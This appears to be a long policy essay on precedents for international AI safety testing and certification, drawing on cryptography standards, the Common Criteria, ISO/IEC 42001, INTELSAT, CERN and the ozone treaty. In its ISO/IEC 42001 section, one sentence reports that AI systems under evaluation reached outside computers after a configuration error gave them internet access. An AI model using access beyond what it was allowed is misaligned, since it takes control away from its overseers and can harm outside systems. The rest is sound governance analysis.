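Richard George, a former NSA cryptographer, denies that the agency ever put a back door in a NIST algorithm. He says the points were random and that nobody knows the relationship between them, according to Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*. Nobody has published the secret number that would prove him wrong. But the leaks make his account hard to accept, and the standard was unsafe either way because users had to trust whoever picked the points. An AI test would have a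 similar weakness if one state's laboratory supplied the questions or the pass mark and refused to explain how it had chosen them.

ISO's formal independence did not protect it here, because the NSA could send experts to the meetings and few other delegates had the time or skill to challenge them. NIST also had too few people who could do so. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's outside advisers on the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, recommended more technical staff, open competitions where appropriate, and the ability to reject the NSA's advice. NIST finalised a revised process in March 2016, after two rounds of public comment.

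### The dispute over the NSA's ciphers

In 2014 the American delegation asked ISO to standardise Simon and Speck, two new NSA ciphers designed for small, cheap devices. Other delegates were suspicious and asked how the designers had chosen the number of rounds and which attacks they had tried. The NSA did not provide an explanation until 2017, and many experts thought it added little to what outsiders had already published. Members of the design team also edited the draft standard, so they were often answering objections to their own work.

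A majority of the countries that voted supported the ciphers at every ballot:

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% |
| Late 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% |

Only the second ballot passed the two-thirds mark, and nearly a third of its votes were negative, which would have been too many at the later main ballot. This is probably why NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* refers to an effective requirement of 75%. In April 2018 the working group voted to cancel the project, with eight countries in favour, four against and four abstaining.

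ISO rejected the two NSA ciphers without finding that they were unsafe. The NSA says it knows of no way to break them and points to more than 70 outside analyses. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer whose team reached the AES final, also doubted that they had back doors, though he acknowledged the risk of using ciphers from the agency (Schneier, 2018, *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*). ISO may therefore have turned down two good ciphers.

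The voting rules were much the same as for Dual EC, but this time enough delegates understood the subject and were willing to object. Many others still did not understand it, and 26 countries abstained in the first ballot. An AI committee with one vote per country would have the same problem, because few countries have people who can tell a good test of a frontier model from a bad one. If the committee relied on the developers' experts, it would also need editors who did not work for the developers.

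### From a standard to a certificate

ISO writes standards but certifies nobody. When a company advertises "ISO certification", another organisation has issued the certificate.

The chain normally has three links. A standard sets out the requirements. A certifier, usually a private company, examines applicants and certifies those that meet them. An accreditation body, generally one per country, checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. Each link has its own ISO standard. An accreditor uses one to judge certifiers and another, ISO/IEC 17025, to judge testing laboratories.

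Accreditors also review one another across borders, so a buyer in Brazil can have some confidence in a certificate from Korea without knowing the company that issued it. The accreditors' two international associations, one for laboratories and one for certifiers, agreed to merge into a single Global Accreditation Cooperation from the start of 2026.

The main conflict of interest is that applicants choose and pay their certifier, so a strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Accreditation limits this problem because a lenient certifier risks losing its accredited status. However, accreditors examine only a sample of a certifier's files and audits, and certifiers pay them too.

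### The Common Criteria arrangement

Governments use a more demanding process for computer security products. The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, lists security requirements and sets out a method for checking whether products meet them. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed in 1998 to accept certificates based on it. Just over thirty states now belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. More than half issue certificates, and the rest only accept them. Together, members certify a few hundred products a year.

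Suppose a Canadian company wants to sell a firewall to the Japanese government. It first writes a "security target", which lists the threats the firewall should resist and the functions that resist them. It then pays an accredited Canadian laboratory to examine the design documents, test the firewall and try to break in. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, supervises the laboratory, reviews its report and issues the certificate. Japan accepts the certificate without repeating the tests.

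The members check one another as well as the products. Before a new country can issue certificates that the others accept, experts from existing members sit in on one of its evaluations. They return periodically to check whether its standards have fallen. Rival AI laboratories would need to see each other at work before trusting each other's scores, and a similar arrangement would let them do so.

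Several members' certifiers are close to intelligence agencies. The NSA runs the American scheme, and the Canadian Centre belongs to Canada's signals intelligence agency. Other members accept their certificates anyway, which is surprising after Dual EC. The arrangement reduces the risk by excluding the strength of ciphers from its scope, so each government can decide which ones to trust. China and Russia do not belong, so the arrangement has never had to work between the most serious rivals.

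### Why recognition stops at the lower levels

The Common Criteria has seven assurance levels, which measure how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, not how secure the product is. At level 2, the laboratory checks basic design information and tries attacks that need little skill. At level 4, it also examines source code. At level 7, the developer must prove mathematically that the design meets its security rules.

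From 2000 the members recognised certificates up to level 4. Since a reform in 2014, they have recognised most only up to level 2. One reason is that a deeper examination requires source code and detailed designs that companies and governments do not want to hand to a foreign laboratory. Another is that results at higher levels depend more on the skill of the testers who attack the product, so two laboratories can reach different conclusions. Governments also buy the most thoroughly tested products to protect their own secrets, and they would rather test those at home.

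European countries went further because they trusted one another more. A separate European agreement recognised certificates for smart cards and similar devices at the highest assurance levels, provided the certifier had qualified for that type of product. The EU replaced this agreement with a common scheme under EU law, which began issuing certificates in 2025.

For the biological-weapon test, states might similarly accept one another's results from a fixed set of automated questions, but repeat any test that relied on experts to draw out a model's abilities. Unfortunately, the tests that rely on experts would matter most for a dangerous model.

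### Cost, delay and certified paperwork

Vendors complained for years that evaluations cost too much and took too long. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that an evaluation could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that some took more than a year. By then the vendor might have released a newer version, which the certificate did not cover. The United Kingdom, one of the founders, stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and now only accepts those issued by other countries.

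Security experts' more basic complaint was that vendors wrote their own security targets, so a product could earn a high level for resisting weak threats. Microsoft obtained a level 4 certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002, but the evaluation assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual or accidental attempts to break in. The certificate did not show that the system would survive determined hackers on the internet. Evaluators also spent much of their time checking that the vendor's documents were complete and consistent.

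The 2014 reform was meant to fix this. For a common type of product, such as disk encryption, groups of vendors, laboratories and government experts now write a shared profile that states the threats and the tests. Vendors that want to meet the profile can no longer choose only threats that are easy to counter, and different laboratories should get the same result. Certificates based on these profiles can still earn recognition up to level 4. This is a clear improvement, but a group must first agree on a profile, and novel products may wait a long time for one.

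Even thorough testing can miss a serious flaw. In 2017 Czech researchers found that a widely used software library on chips made by Infineon, a German company, generated weak encryption keys. Laboratories had examined such chips at level 5 and above. Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards that used the chips. The researchers found the flaw by studying large numbers of keys, which is a good argument for letting outsiders keep testing a product after it is certified.

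An AI certificate would also need a shared profile, so that a developer could not set itself an easy test, and it would have to be updated as the product changed. Federico Fusco, a legal scholar quoted in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, argues that a risk rating should cover a model as the developer will deploy it and should be reviewed after updates or safeguard failures.

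### ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for AI management

AI companies can already get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate through the ordinary accreditation chain. The standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work. The organisation has to assess risks and the effects of its AI systems on people, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave some out if it justifies the decision.

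Auditors first read the organisation's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether the organisation follows its procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. It covers only the part of the business named in its scope, which may be a single cloud service.

| | Common Criteria | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines | An accredited laboratory | Auditors from a certification company |
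| Who certifies | A national certification body | The same certification company |
| Who checks the certifier | Certifiers from other member states | A national accreditation body |
| What the certificate covers | One version of a product | How an organisation manages its AI work |
| Who accepts it | Member governments, up to an agreed level | Any customer or regulator who chooses to |

If a developer's own rules require a biological-weapon test before every release, an auditor can check that staff ran it and that a manager reviewed the score. The auditor does not rerun the test or decide whether the threshold is sensible. A developer could therefore set a careless threshold, follow its procedure perfectly and keep its certificate. A small laboratory that keeps poor records would fail the audit even if its model were very safe.

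Large companies adopted the standard quickly, probably because business customers ask for such certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025, and Microsoft and Google also obtained them for some of their AI services. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic reported in 2026 that systems it was evaluating had reached outside computers after a configuration error gave them internet access. A customer would have been wrong to treat the certificate as proof of safe testing, but the incident doesn't prove that the auditors made a mistake, since a well-managed company can still have accidents.

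The certificate still has some value because it makes a company name the people responsible for each risk, and its records would help an outside inspector later. An international body could make it a condition for joining a scheme that shares techniques, but not a substitute for testing the models.

### New standards for testing AI

ISO and the IEC filled some of the gaps in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on people and society. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the companies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. Accreditors previously had to judge these certifiers mostly by general rules for management audits. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 gives an overview of how to test AI systems. The committee also began work on red-teaming and on judging the quality of text generators.

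These documents make testing more consistent, but they set no threshold for dangerous capabilities. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes*, Fort argues that like-minded states are best placed to agree on thresholds, because these depend on how much risk a society will accept. The United States and China could start with procedures for responding to incidents, and a worldwide committee could work on shared technical methods. National AI institutes would take part in all three groups and keep them consistent. This division is sensible, though a threshold agreed without China would not cover some of the leading developers.

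The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is also expanding its work. In July 2026, with the backing of 54 governments, it launched a group on identity and trust for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its security committee went from eight projects on such agents to 25 in a year. At the committee's June meeting, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from developing countries that borrow from the World Bank, so the ITU may give these countries more of a voice than the developers' home governments do. But Fort reports criticism that the ITU's weak procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have stopped taking part.

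None of these committees can make a developer follow its standards. A government can do that by referring to a standard in law, as the EU does for many products, but delays in writing the standard then do more harm. European committees missed their original April 2025 deadline for the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act. States have also not settled whether they would recognise one another's evaluations of frontier models. The Common Criteria members could agree to recognise one another's evaluations of firewalls because they had a shared method and had watched one another's laboratories use it. AI testers do not yet have a comparable method for dangerous capabilities.

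## INTELSAT, CERN and the proposed joint AI safety laboratory

States that build something together can all claim, as joint owners, a right to know how it works. INTELSAT, a consortium founded in 1964, owned the first worldwide system of communications satellites. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has since 1954 built accelerators too expensive for any one European country. Proposals for a joint AI laboratory borrow from one or the other. Such a laboratory would develop safety techniques itself, whereas ICAO and the IAEA mostly collect other people's methods and check whether states use them, and Common Criteria laboratories test products that companies have already built.

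### How INTELSAT began

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in much of the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It chose to share this lead although its allies put little pressure on it to do so. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, the US government wanted a quick success and more influence in developing countries, and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries.

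In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global satellite communications system with other countries. Comsat sold half its shares to telecommunications companies and half to the public, raising $200 million. The President appointed three of its fifteen directors. In 1964 the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that founded INTELSAT. By then Comsat had ordered INTELSAT's first satellite.

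Each INTELSAT member contributed part of the capital and paid a charge for using the system. In exchange, it got satellite service, a return on its investment, free access to the project's inventions and technical data, and the right to run its own ground stations.

An INTELSAT member's investment and votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States just over 60% of the votes. Members that joined later could together hold at most 17%, so the American share could not fall below 50.5% and no decision could pass without American support.

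The allies had some protection, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed at least four percentage points from Europe. If the members disagreed for 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Europe could then delay a launch but not block it if the other three allies sided with the United States. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

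Comsat managed the system for a committee of the members and also cast the American votes on that committee. The other members could block its largest decisions but could not make it do anything it opposed. The system's technical arm therefore also helped govern it, though Comsat was a national company with American shareholders. Comsat worked quickly. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the system reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

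European members complained that Comsat used its position to win business for American aerospace companies. INTELSAT was supposed to spread contracts in proportion to investment, but only where a country's companies could compete on price and quality. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded they lacked the technology.

### What INTELSAT shared and what the United States kept back

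A communications satellite needs ground stations, which exchange signals with it through large dish aerials and connect it to local telephone networks. Each country owned and ran its own stations, so INTELSAT needed competent engineers in every country. Trade groups organised seminars through the 1960s and 1970s, mostly with American and British speakers. Christine Evans and Lars Lundgren, in their history of satellite communications, describe topics ranging from correcting interference to training staff and choosing a station's reference books. But the speakers mostly lectured, and station managers complained that they could not ask about their own problems.

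The seminars became more interactive as the equipment grew more complicated. Around 1980, new satellites began to use extra frequency bands and to send two signals on the same frequency by orienting their waves differently. Every station had to adjust or refit its antenna, and a general lecture could not cover so many different installations. American and Russian engineers had to work together on warhead safety for much the same reason.

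Some of this knowledge reached America's rivals. The Soviet Union set up its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. By 1979 the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania were also using INTELSAT ground stations. American officials thought their lead was too large for Intersputnik to threaten, and they wanted to draw the Soviet Union into INTELSAT's system. But in 1972 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, objected to selling ground-station equipment to China because it could improve Chinese military communications.

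The United States was much stricter about rockets, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead. It restricted exports of important launch components, and until 1983 every INTELSAT satellite took off from Florida, though INTELSAT's rules did not require this. Most members had little reason to object, since buying satellite service was far cheaper than developing a rocket.

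In the early 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German satellite, on the condition that its owners not use it to compete commercially with INTELSAT. France objected, and went on to lead the development of Ariane, a European rocket that first flew in 1979. In 1983 Ariane launched an INTELSAT satellite.

A joint AI laboratory could also share some techniques and withhold others, but the division would be less clear because some skills used to test models also help to make them more powerful, whereas a dish aerial cannot be used to launch a missile. A country that cannot get a technique might develop its own, as France did with rockets.

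### Why Comsat lost control, and why INTELSAT became a company

European governments accepted American terms in 1964 partly because the terms were temporary. The United States had wanted a quick agreement and had promised to renegotiate. Talks on the definitive agreements began in February 1969, and the agreements took effect four years later.

INTELSAT's definitive agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. Management passed from Comsat to INTELSAT's own staff by 1979. Each country had one vote in a new assembly, while votes on the board that oversaw daily management still reflected members' shares. Members could also set up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed, if they followed an agreed procedure. The United States had expected to lose influence, and by then it had a working global system and a long lead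 over the Soviet one.

The same sequence would let the country leading in AI start quickly while reassuring its partners about the future. But the promise to renegotiate was credible in the 1960s partly because a global system depended on other countries' ground stations. A country that used a joint project to build much more powerful AI might no longer need its partners when the time came to give up control.

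INTELSAT's later decline had more to do with competition than with its voting rules. Domestic satellites took some of its business in the 1970s, regional systems followed in the 1980s, and undersea fibre-optic cables took many of its telephone calls in the 1990s. INTELSAT could not charge poor countries more than rich ones for the same service, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them everywhere. After the Cold War, the United States also had much less interest in winning over developing countries. In 2001 the members turned INTELSAT into a private company but kept a small intergovernmental body to check that it still served poorer countries. A joint AI project could lose its members' support in the same way if they could get equally good models elsewhere.

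### CERN's Council, scientists and budget

CERN had 23 member states in 2024, and Estonia and Slovenia have since joined. Each member state has one vote on the governing Council and sends two delegates, usually an official and a scientist. Accounts of the voting rule differ. Sir Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a former director-general who wrote the CERN chapter in Microsoft's collection of case studies, says two thirds must agree on most matters. New members, major projects and changes to the founding convention need unanimity. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes a simple majority as the normal rule. The difference matters less because delegates usually negotiate until they agree.

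Each country had one vote at CERN, so small contributors could outvote large ones on spending. In 1991 CERN decided that the Finance Committee's recommendations also needed support from countries that together paid 55% of the contributions. The threshold later rose to 70%. CERN started with equal votes and INTELSAT with weighted ones, but both ended up combining the two.

The Scientific Policy Committee advises the Council on research priorities, measures CERN's progress against annual goals and oversees senior appointments. Its members are eminent scientists, some from non-member countries, whom the Council appoints to act as individuals. The committee cannot approve a new accelerator, but governments have mostly trusted the laboratory's technical judgement. Llewellyn Smith counts only one major review of CERN's management, in the 1980s, when the United Kingdom was considering leaving. He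 contrasts this with the Superconducting Super Collider, an American accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993. Historians partly blame its failure on almost continuous government reviews.

Few ministers have strong views on which particle CERN should look for next, so it is easier for them to defer to the scientists. They would probably care much more if an AI laboratory found a dangerous flaw in a model from their own country.

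CERN's basic funding formula is simple:

member's share of the budget = member's national income ÷ combined national income of all members

CERN calculates each member's contribution from its net national income over the previous three years, adjusted for economic trends and exchange rates. A country with 4% of the members' combined income would pay 48 million Swiss francs toward a budget of 1.2 billion. The Council caps the largest contributions and can reduce a country's payment in hard times.

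CERN's members pay in cash, so it can buy from the cheapest supplier. At ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, members mostly contribute parts, and splitting large components between countries has raised costs and caused technical problems. CERN still tries to spread its contracts among its members. It divides each country's share of the contracts by its share of the budget. A country that pays 4% of the budget and has won 3% of the contracts has a ratio of 0.75, and its companies may get a chance to match a lower bid from a company in a country with a ratio of at least 1. An AI laboratory would find it harder to share out the work, because it would spend most of its money on computing equipment that few countries can supply.

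### Why CERN can publish everything

CERN's convention bars military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. CERN also licenses its technology to companies and files patents only when a patent would make the technology more attractive to them.

CERN's members lose very little by publishing their results. Knowing the mass of the Higgs boson, a particle CERN discovered in 2012, doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and nobody can repeat the experiment without an enormous accelerator. Publishing also lets physicists elsewhere look for mistakes.

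Many AI safety results could be just as public, but not the questions in the biological-weapon test or a method for removing a model's safeguards. Ho and colleagues would let member states jointly own an AI laboratory's commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. This does not settle what to do with a result that is dangerous to share. The laboratory might give it only to members with good security, but the other members would then have less reason to pay for the research.

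Politics has disrupted CERN's collaborations even though its research is open. CERN kept up contacts with scientists in communist countries during the Cold War and welcomed many Chinese scientists in the 1980s. But its Council suspended Russia's observer status in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and let its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire in 2024. An AI laboratory would have more secrets to protect, so politics would probably disrupt it more.

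### Four proposals for AI

Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project and the CERN-like body that Chatham House examines would focus on safety research. Other proposals would have states build frontier models together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

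| | AI Safety Project | CERN-like body | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would own it | Governments, possibly with companies and civil society | Member states | The United States, its allies and companies | Nine founding states, with later investors |
| Which models it would use | Companies' models, by agreement | Companies' models and training data, by agreement | Its own | Its own, built by contractors |
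| Computing power | Its own large supply | Its own data centres | Jointly bought chips in the United States | Data centres in the founding countries, half of the capacity in the United States |
| Who could take results home | Anyone, for safety findings; members, for commercial inventions | Anyone, for shared tests and tools | Participants, through an interface or as weights held by licensed organisations | Founders hold encrypted parts of the weights; cooperating states get restricted use |

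Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, AI developers and civil society groups to start the Safety Project. They want broad membership later, so that developers around the world recognise its research. Chatham House says a CERN-like body could compare models from competing companies, which no company could do alone. It also warns that technical research would miss dangers that appear only when people use a model for a particular purpose.

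Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 program, in which the United States developed a fighter aircraft with allies that shared the cost. The American government would consult its partners, who could object or leave, but it would make the final decisions. The partnership would commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, build a computing cluster with them and train a model. If this pilot went well, the partnership would build larger clusters and eventually absorb private frontier projects.

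Cost is one reason to include allies. In 2024, Belfield thought a single frontier training run could cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the cluster about ten times as much. Allies also control important parts of the chip supply chain. Belfield ranks the partnership above a purely private or purely American project for safety and legitimacy, but last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

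Forethought's plan copies INTELSAT more closely. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold a 52% share, enough to win ordinary votes alone, and the other eight would hold 15% between them. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If votes exactly matched these shares, the nine founders together would have 67%, so the United States would need nearly all of them, or some votes from later members, to pass a major decision.

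Leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to seize control. Members would also agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. Like INTELSAT's founders, they would start with an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever came sooner. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

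Both development projects would be poor ways to pass safety techniques to China. Belfield excludes China because of the risk of espionage, though he suggests that the partnership could share edited test results to reassure it. Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder. A body that trains frontier models also could not convincingly certify them, so another organisation would have to test them. Belfield would have a separate international agency oversee the partnership and the organisations that receive its models.

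SESAME, a research centre in Jordan that produces intense X-rays and other light for studying materials, is a more encouraging precedent for including rivals. Its members include Iran, Israel and Palestine. Llewellyn Smith thinks UNESCO's involvement made joining easier because SESAME's potential members already belonged to that UN agency. A similar AI laboratory could start with models that anyone can download, so that neither the United States nor China would have to expose its best ones.

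### Whether companies would let the researchers in

Ho and colleagues doubt that developers would give a joint laboratory enough access to their models. A visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. To reduce these risks, they mainly suggest limiting the laboratory's membership, keeping sensitive information in separate compartments and having reviewers inside the laboratory check the results. Much of the research also doesn't require the newest model. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model, needs access to the weights, but an older model may be good enough.

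This is a reasonable answer for developing techniques, since researchers could use a freely available model to design a better test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, then pass the test to people with access to new models. It is weaker for certification, because a certificate has to cover the model a company is about to release. Limiting membership would also exclude some of the countries that most need the techniques.

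Chatham House notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have promised access to selected researchers, but it questions how much such promises mean without legal requirements. Aerospace companies, by contrast, must share certain safety information. A law would make access more dependable, but the governments that host the main developers would have to pass it. Even then, the laboratory would usually learn of a problem after the developer did.

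A project that trained its own models would not need to ask companies for access, but it would have to spend as much as they do. Its members would also have much the same argument among themselves about who could hold the weights.

### Whether the researchers should stay where they are

Ho and colleagues also object that a joint laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. Researchers may understand a model better if they work beside the people who train it, and companies need their own experts to notice problems early. Ho and colleagues suggest that company researchers could hold joint appointments or advise the laboratory part-time. They also think the problem may shrink if safety work becomes a separate profession with its own established practices.

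Supporters of a CERN-like body think it would bring new people into the field. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist quoted by Chatham House, imagines it as a "beacon" for talent from around the world. It could give academics an alternative to working for a large technology company, and give researchers in poorer countries the computing power they lack. But the best candidates may not come if the laboratory pays much less than companies do or has only older models to study.

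CERN's staffing suggests a better way to handle this problem. More than 13,000 physicists use its facilities, but it employs only about 3,390 staff and fellows. Many of the users' home institutions build parts of the detectors and ship them to Geneva. A research laboratory for AI safety could work this way too, although Llewellyn Smith assumes that an organisation set up to govern AI would not. If 100 safety researchers each visited for three months a year, their employers would lose 25 years of work annually, instead of the 100 they would lose if the researchers moved there full-time. The visitors would also go home having practised the new techniques.

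Companies might still hesitate to send people who know their secrets to work beside a competitor's staff. Joint appointments would also be unsuitable for certification, because a researcher on a developer's payroll should not help decide whether that developer's model passes. Visiting company researchers could develop the biological-weapon test, but the laboratory would need its own staff to run it on those companies' models.

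## Panels that advise: the ozone treaty and the UN panel on AI

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Its expert panels can't restrict a chemical, but governments must regularly review the treaty's limits based on the panels' reports. A fund helps poorer countries pay for safer technology. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

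AI has two international scientific assessments, one written by a UN panel of 40 experts and the other by a group that the British government first assembled. No treaty or fund depends on either, so governments can choose not to act on the findings.

### Who sits on the ozone panel

The treaty has three panels. One follows the state of the ozone layer, and another studies how ozone loss affects health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, finds out whether industry can do without a chemical and what the alternatives would cost. It is the most useful comparison for AI safety techniques because it judges whether a safer method works in practice.

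The technology panel should have 18 to 22 members, about half of them from developing countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*. Five committees of about 20 experts each do the detailed work on foams, fire suppression, refrigeration, medical and chemical uses, and methyl bromide, a pesticide.

Governments nominate the panel's members, and the Meeting of the Parties, the treaty's annual conference, appoints them for up to four years at a time. Current government representatives cannot serve. Members volunteer their time and take no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. Many of them work for or advise companies that make or use the chemicals, since few other people know whether a new refrigerant will ruin a compressor.

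The experts meet without observers and write their reports by consensus, but they must record minority views. The senior panel can attach comments to a specialist committee's final report, but it must forward the report without changing its substance, even when the findings are unwelcome.

The parties decide what the experts work on. They ask for a progress report every year, a full assessment about every four years, and answers to particular questions, such as which technologies can safely destroy old stocks. The panel can tell them that an alternative exists and what it costs, but it is not allowed to recommend a ban or judge a country's own plans. It therefore has no power like ICAO's to score a national regulator.

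### How a finding becomes a tighter limit

Article 6 of the treaty requires the parties to reassess their limits at least every four years, using the panels' information. Each year the experts' reports go first to a working group of all the parties, usually in June or July, and then to the Meeting of the Parties near the end of the year.

If the treaty already covers a chemical, the parties can tighten its limit through an "adjustment". They normally negotiate until everyone agrees. If that fails, they can pass the adjustment with two thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing countries voting and the other countries voting. It binds every party about six months after official notification, even those that voted against it, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

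This is stricter than the system in aviation, where a country can opt out of a new ICAO standard by declaring a difference. A treaty on AI could use the ozone treaty's two procedures. Members would first ratify a requirement that developers run the biological-weapon test. After a technical panel reported on new evidence, they could lower the test's threshold by adjustment, which would be much faster than negotiating another treaty.

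### Methyl bromide, from report to phase-out

Farmers used to inject methyl bromide into the soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes, because it kills worms, fungi and weeds at once. In 1992 a UN scientific assessment identified it as a significant threat to the ozone layer. The parties added it to the treaty that November, with a freeze for rich countries from 1995.

The methyl bromide committee reported in 1994 that growers had, or would soon have, alternatives for roughly 90% of the chemical's uses. In 1995 the parties agreed that rich countries would stop using it by 2010, and two years later they brought the date forward to 2005. Rich countries had to cut their use by 25% by 1999, 50% by 2001 and 70% by 2003. Developing countries had until 2015, and the treaty's fund paid for projects that taught farmers other methods, such as steaming the soil or grafting plants onto resistant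 roots.

A country could still ask for a "critical use" exemption after its deadline. It had to show that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market, and that growers had no alternative they could afford and use safely. The Ozone Secretariat describes a yearly procedure that still operates:

1. The country submits its request by 24 January.
2. The methyl bromide committee publishes initial recommendations, normally in May.
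3. All parties discuss them in June or July, and the country can supply more information.
4. The committee makes its final recommendations.
5. The parties decide at their meeting at the end of the year.

The first requests for exemptions caused a serious dispute. The United States wanted to keep using, in 2005, more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991, and the parties could not reach agreement at their 2003 meeting. They called a special meeting in March 2004 and approved most of the US request. The sociologist Brian Gareau argued in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that the treaty had begun to protect markets, in this case for Californian strawberries, to the detriment of the ozone layer.

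Gareau's criticism is fair for the early years, but the exemptions later shrank. American growers had to justify their use each year, and their last exemption ended in 2016. By the early 2020s only a few countries still applied for exemptions, which totalled a few dozen tonnes. The exemptions slowed the phase-out, but they probably made it easier for the United States to accept an early deadline.

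The experts can't make governments act, even after showing that a substitute works. The treaty's limits have never covered methyl bromide that exporters use to kill pests in timber, grain and other goods before shipment. In 2023 the parties failed to agree on what to do about these uses even where alternatives exist, according to EnviroNews Nigeria (2023). Rich countries stopped producing halons for most purposes at the end of 1993. Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires, and the parties discussed it again in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

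### The Multilateral Fund

Poorer countries had little reason to give up cheap chemicals that rich countries had used for decades. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $900,000 to convert its production line, including $200,000 for an unrelated upgrade. The new refrigerant also adds $50,000 a year to its costs, and the Fund agrees to cover two years of that increase. The grant would be $900,000 − $200,000 + $100,000, or $800,000.

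The UN's development, environment and industrial agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects. They buy equipment, train technicians and help governments write import rules. The technology panel identifies methods that work, and these organisations, which have money and staff in the country, transfer them.

The Fund's board, called the Executive Committee, has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the 2026 members include Brazil, India and Lesotho in the first group and France, Japan and the United States in the second. If the members can't reach consensus, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. When all 14 vote, that means ten votes, with at least four from each group, so neither donors nor recipients can decide funding or its conditions alone. INTELSAT gave more votes to countries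 that used and paid for more of the system, but developing countries would hardly have trusted a board with votes weighted that way to judge their requests.

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants to 144 developing countries for 10,584 projects, or about $425,000 per project. In 2025 the Executive Committee approved another 286 projects worth $138.2 million, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025). Of these, 109 projects worth $52.6 million were for reducing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs replaced many older refrigerants and don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut their use.

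Rich countries refill the Fund every three years after the technology panel estimates how much it will need. In its latest estimate, the May 2026 *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), the panel estimated a need of between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November the parties agreed on $695 million, between 41% and 57% of the estimated need. Only $360 million is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years, as EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports. Many delegates said the total was too little.

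The new budget is also 28% smaller than the record $965 million for the previous three years. The gap may do less damage than it seems to, because the projects approved in 2025 cost less than half of an equal one-year share of the previous budget. Still, the parties chose a much lower figure than the one they had requested from their own experts.

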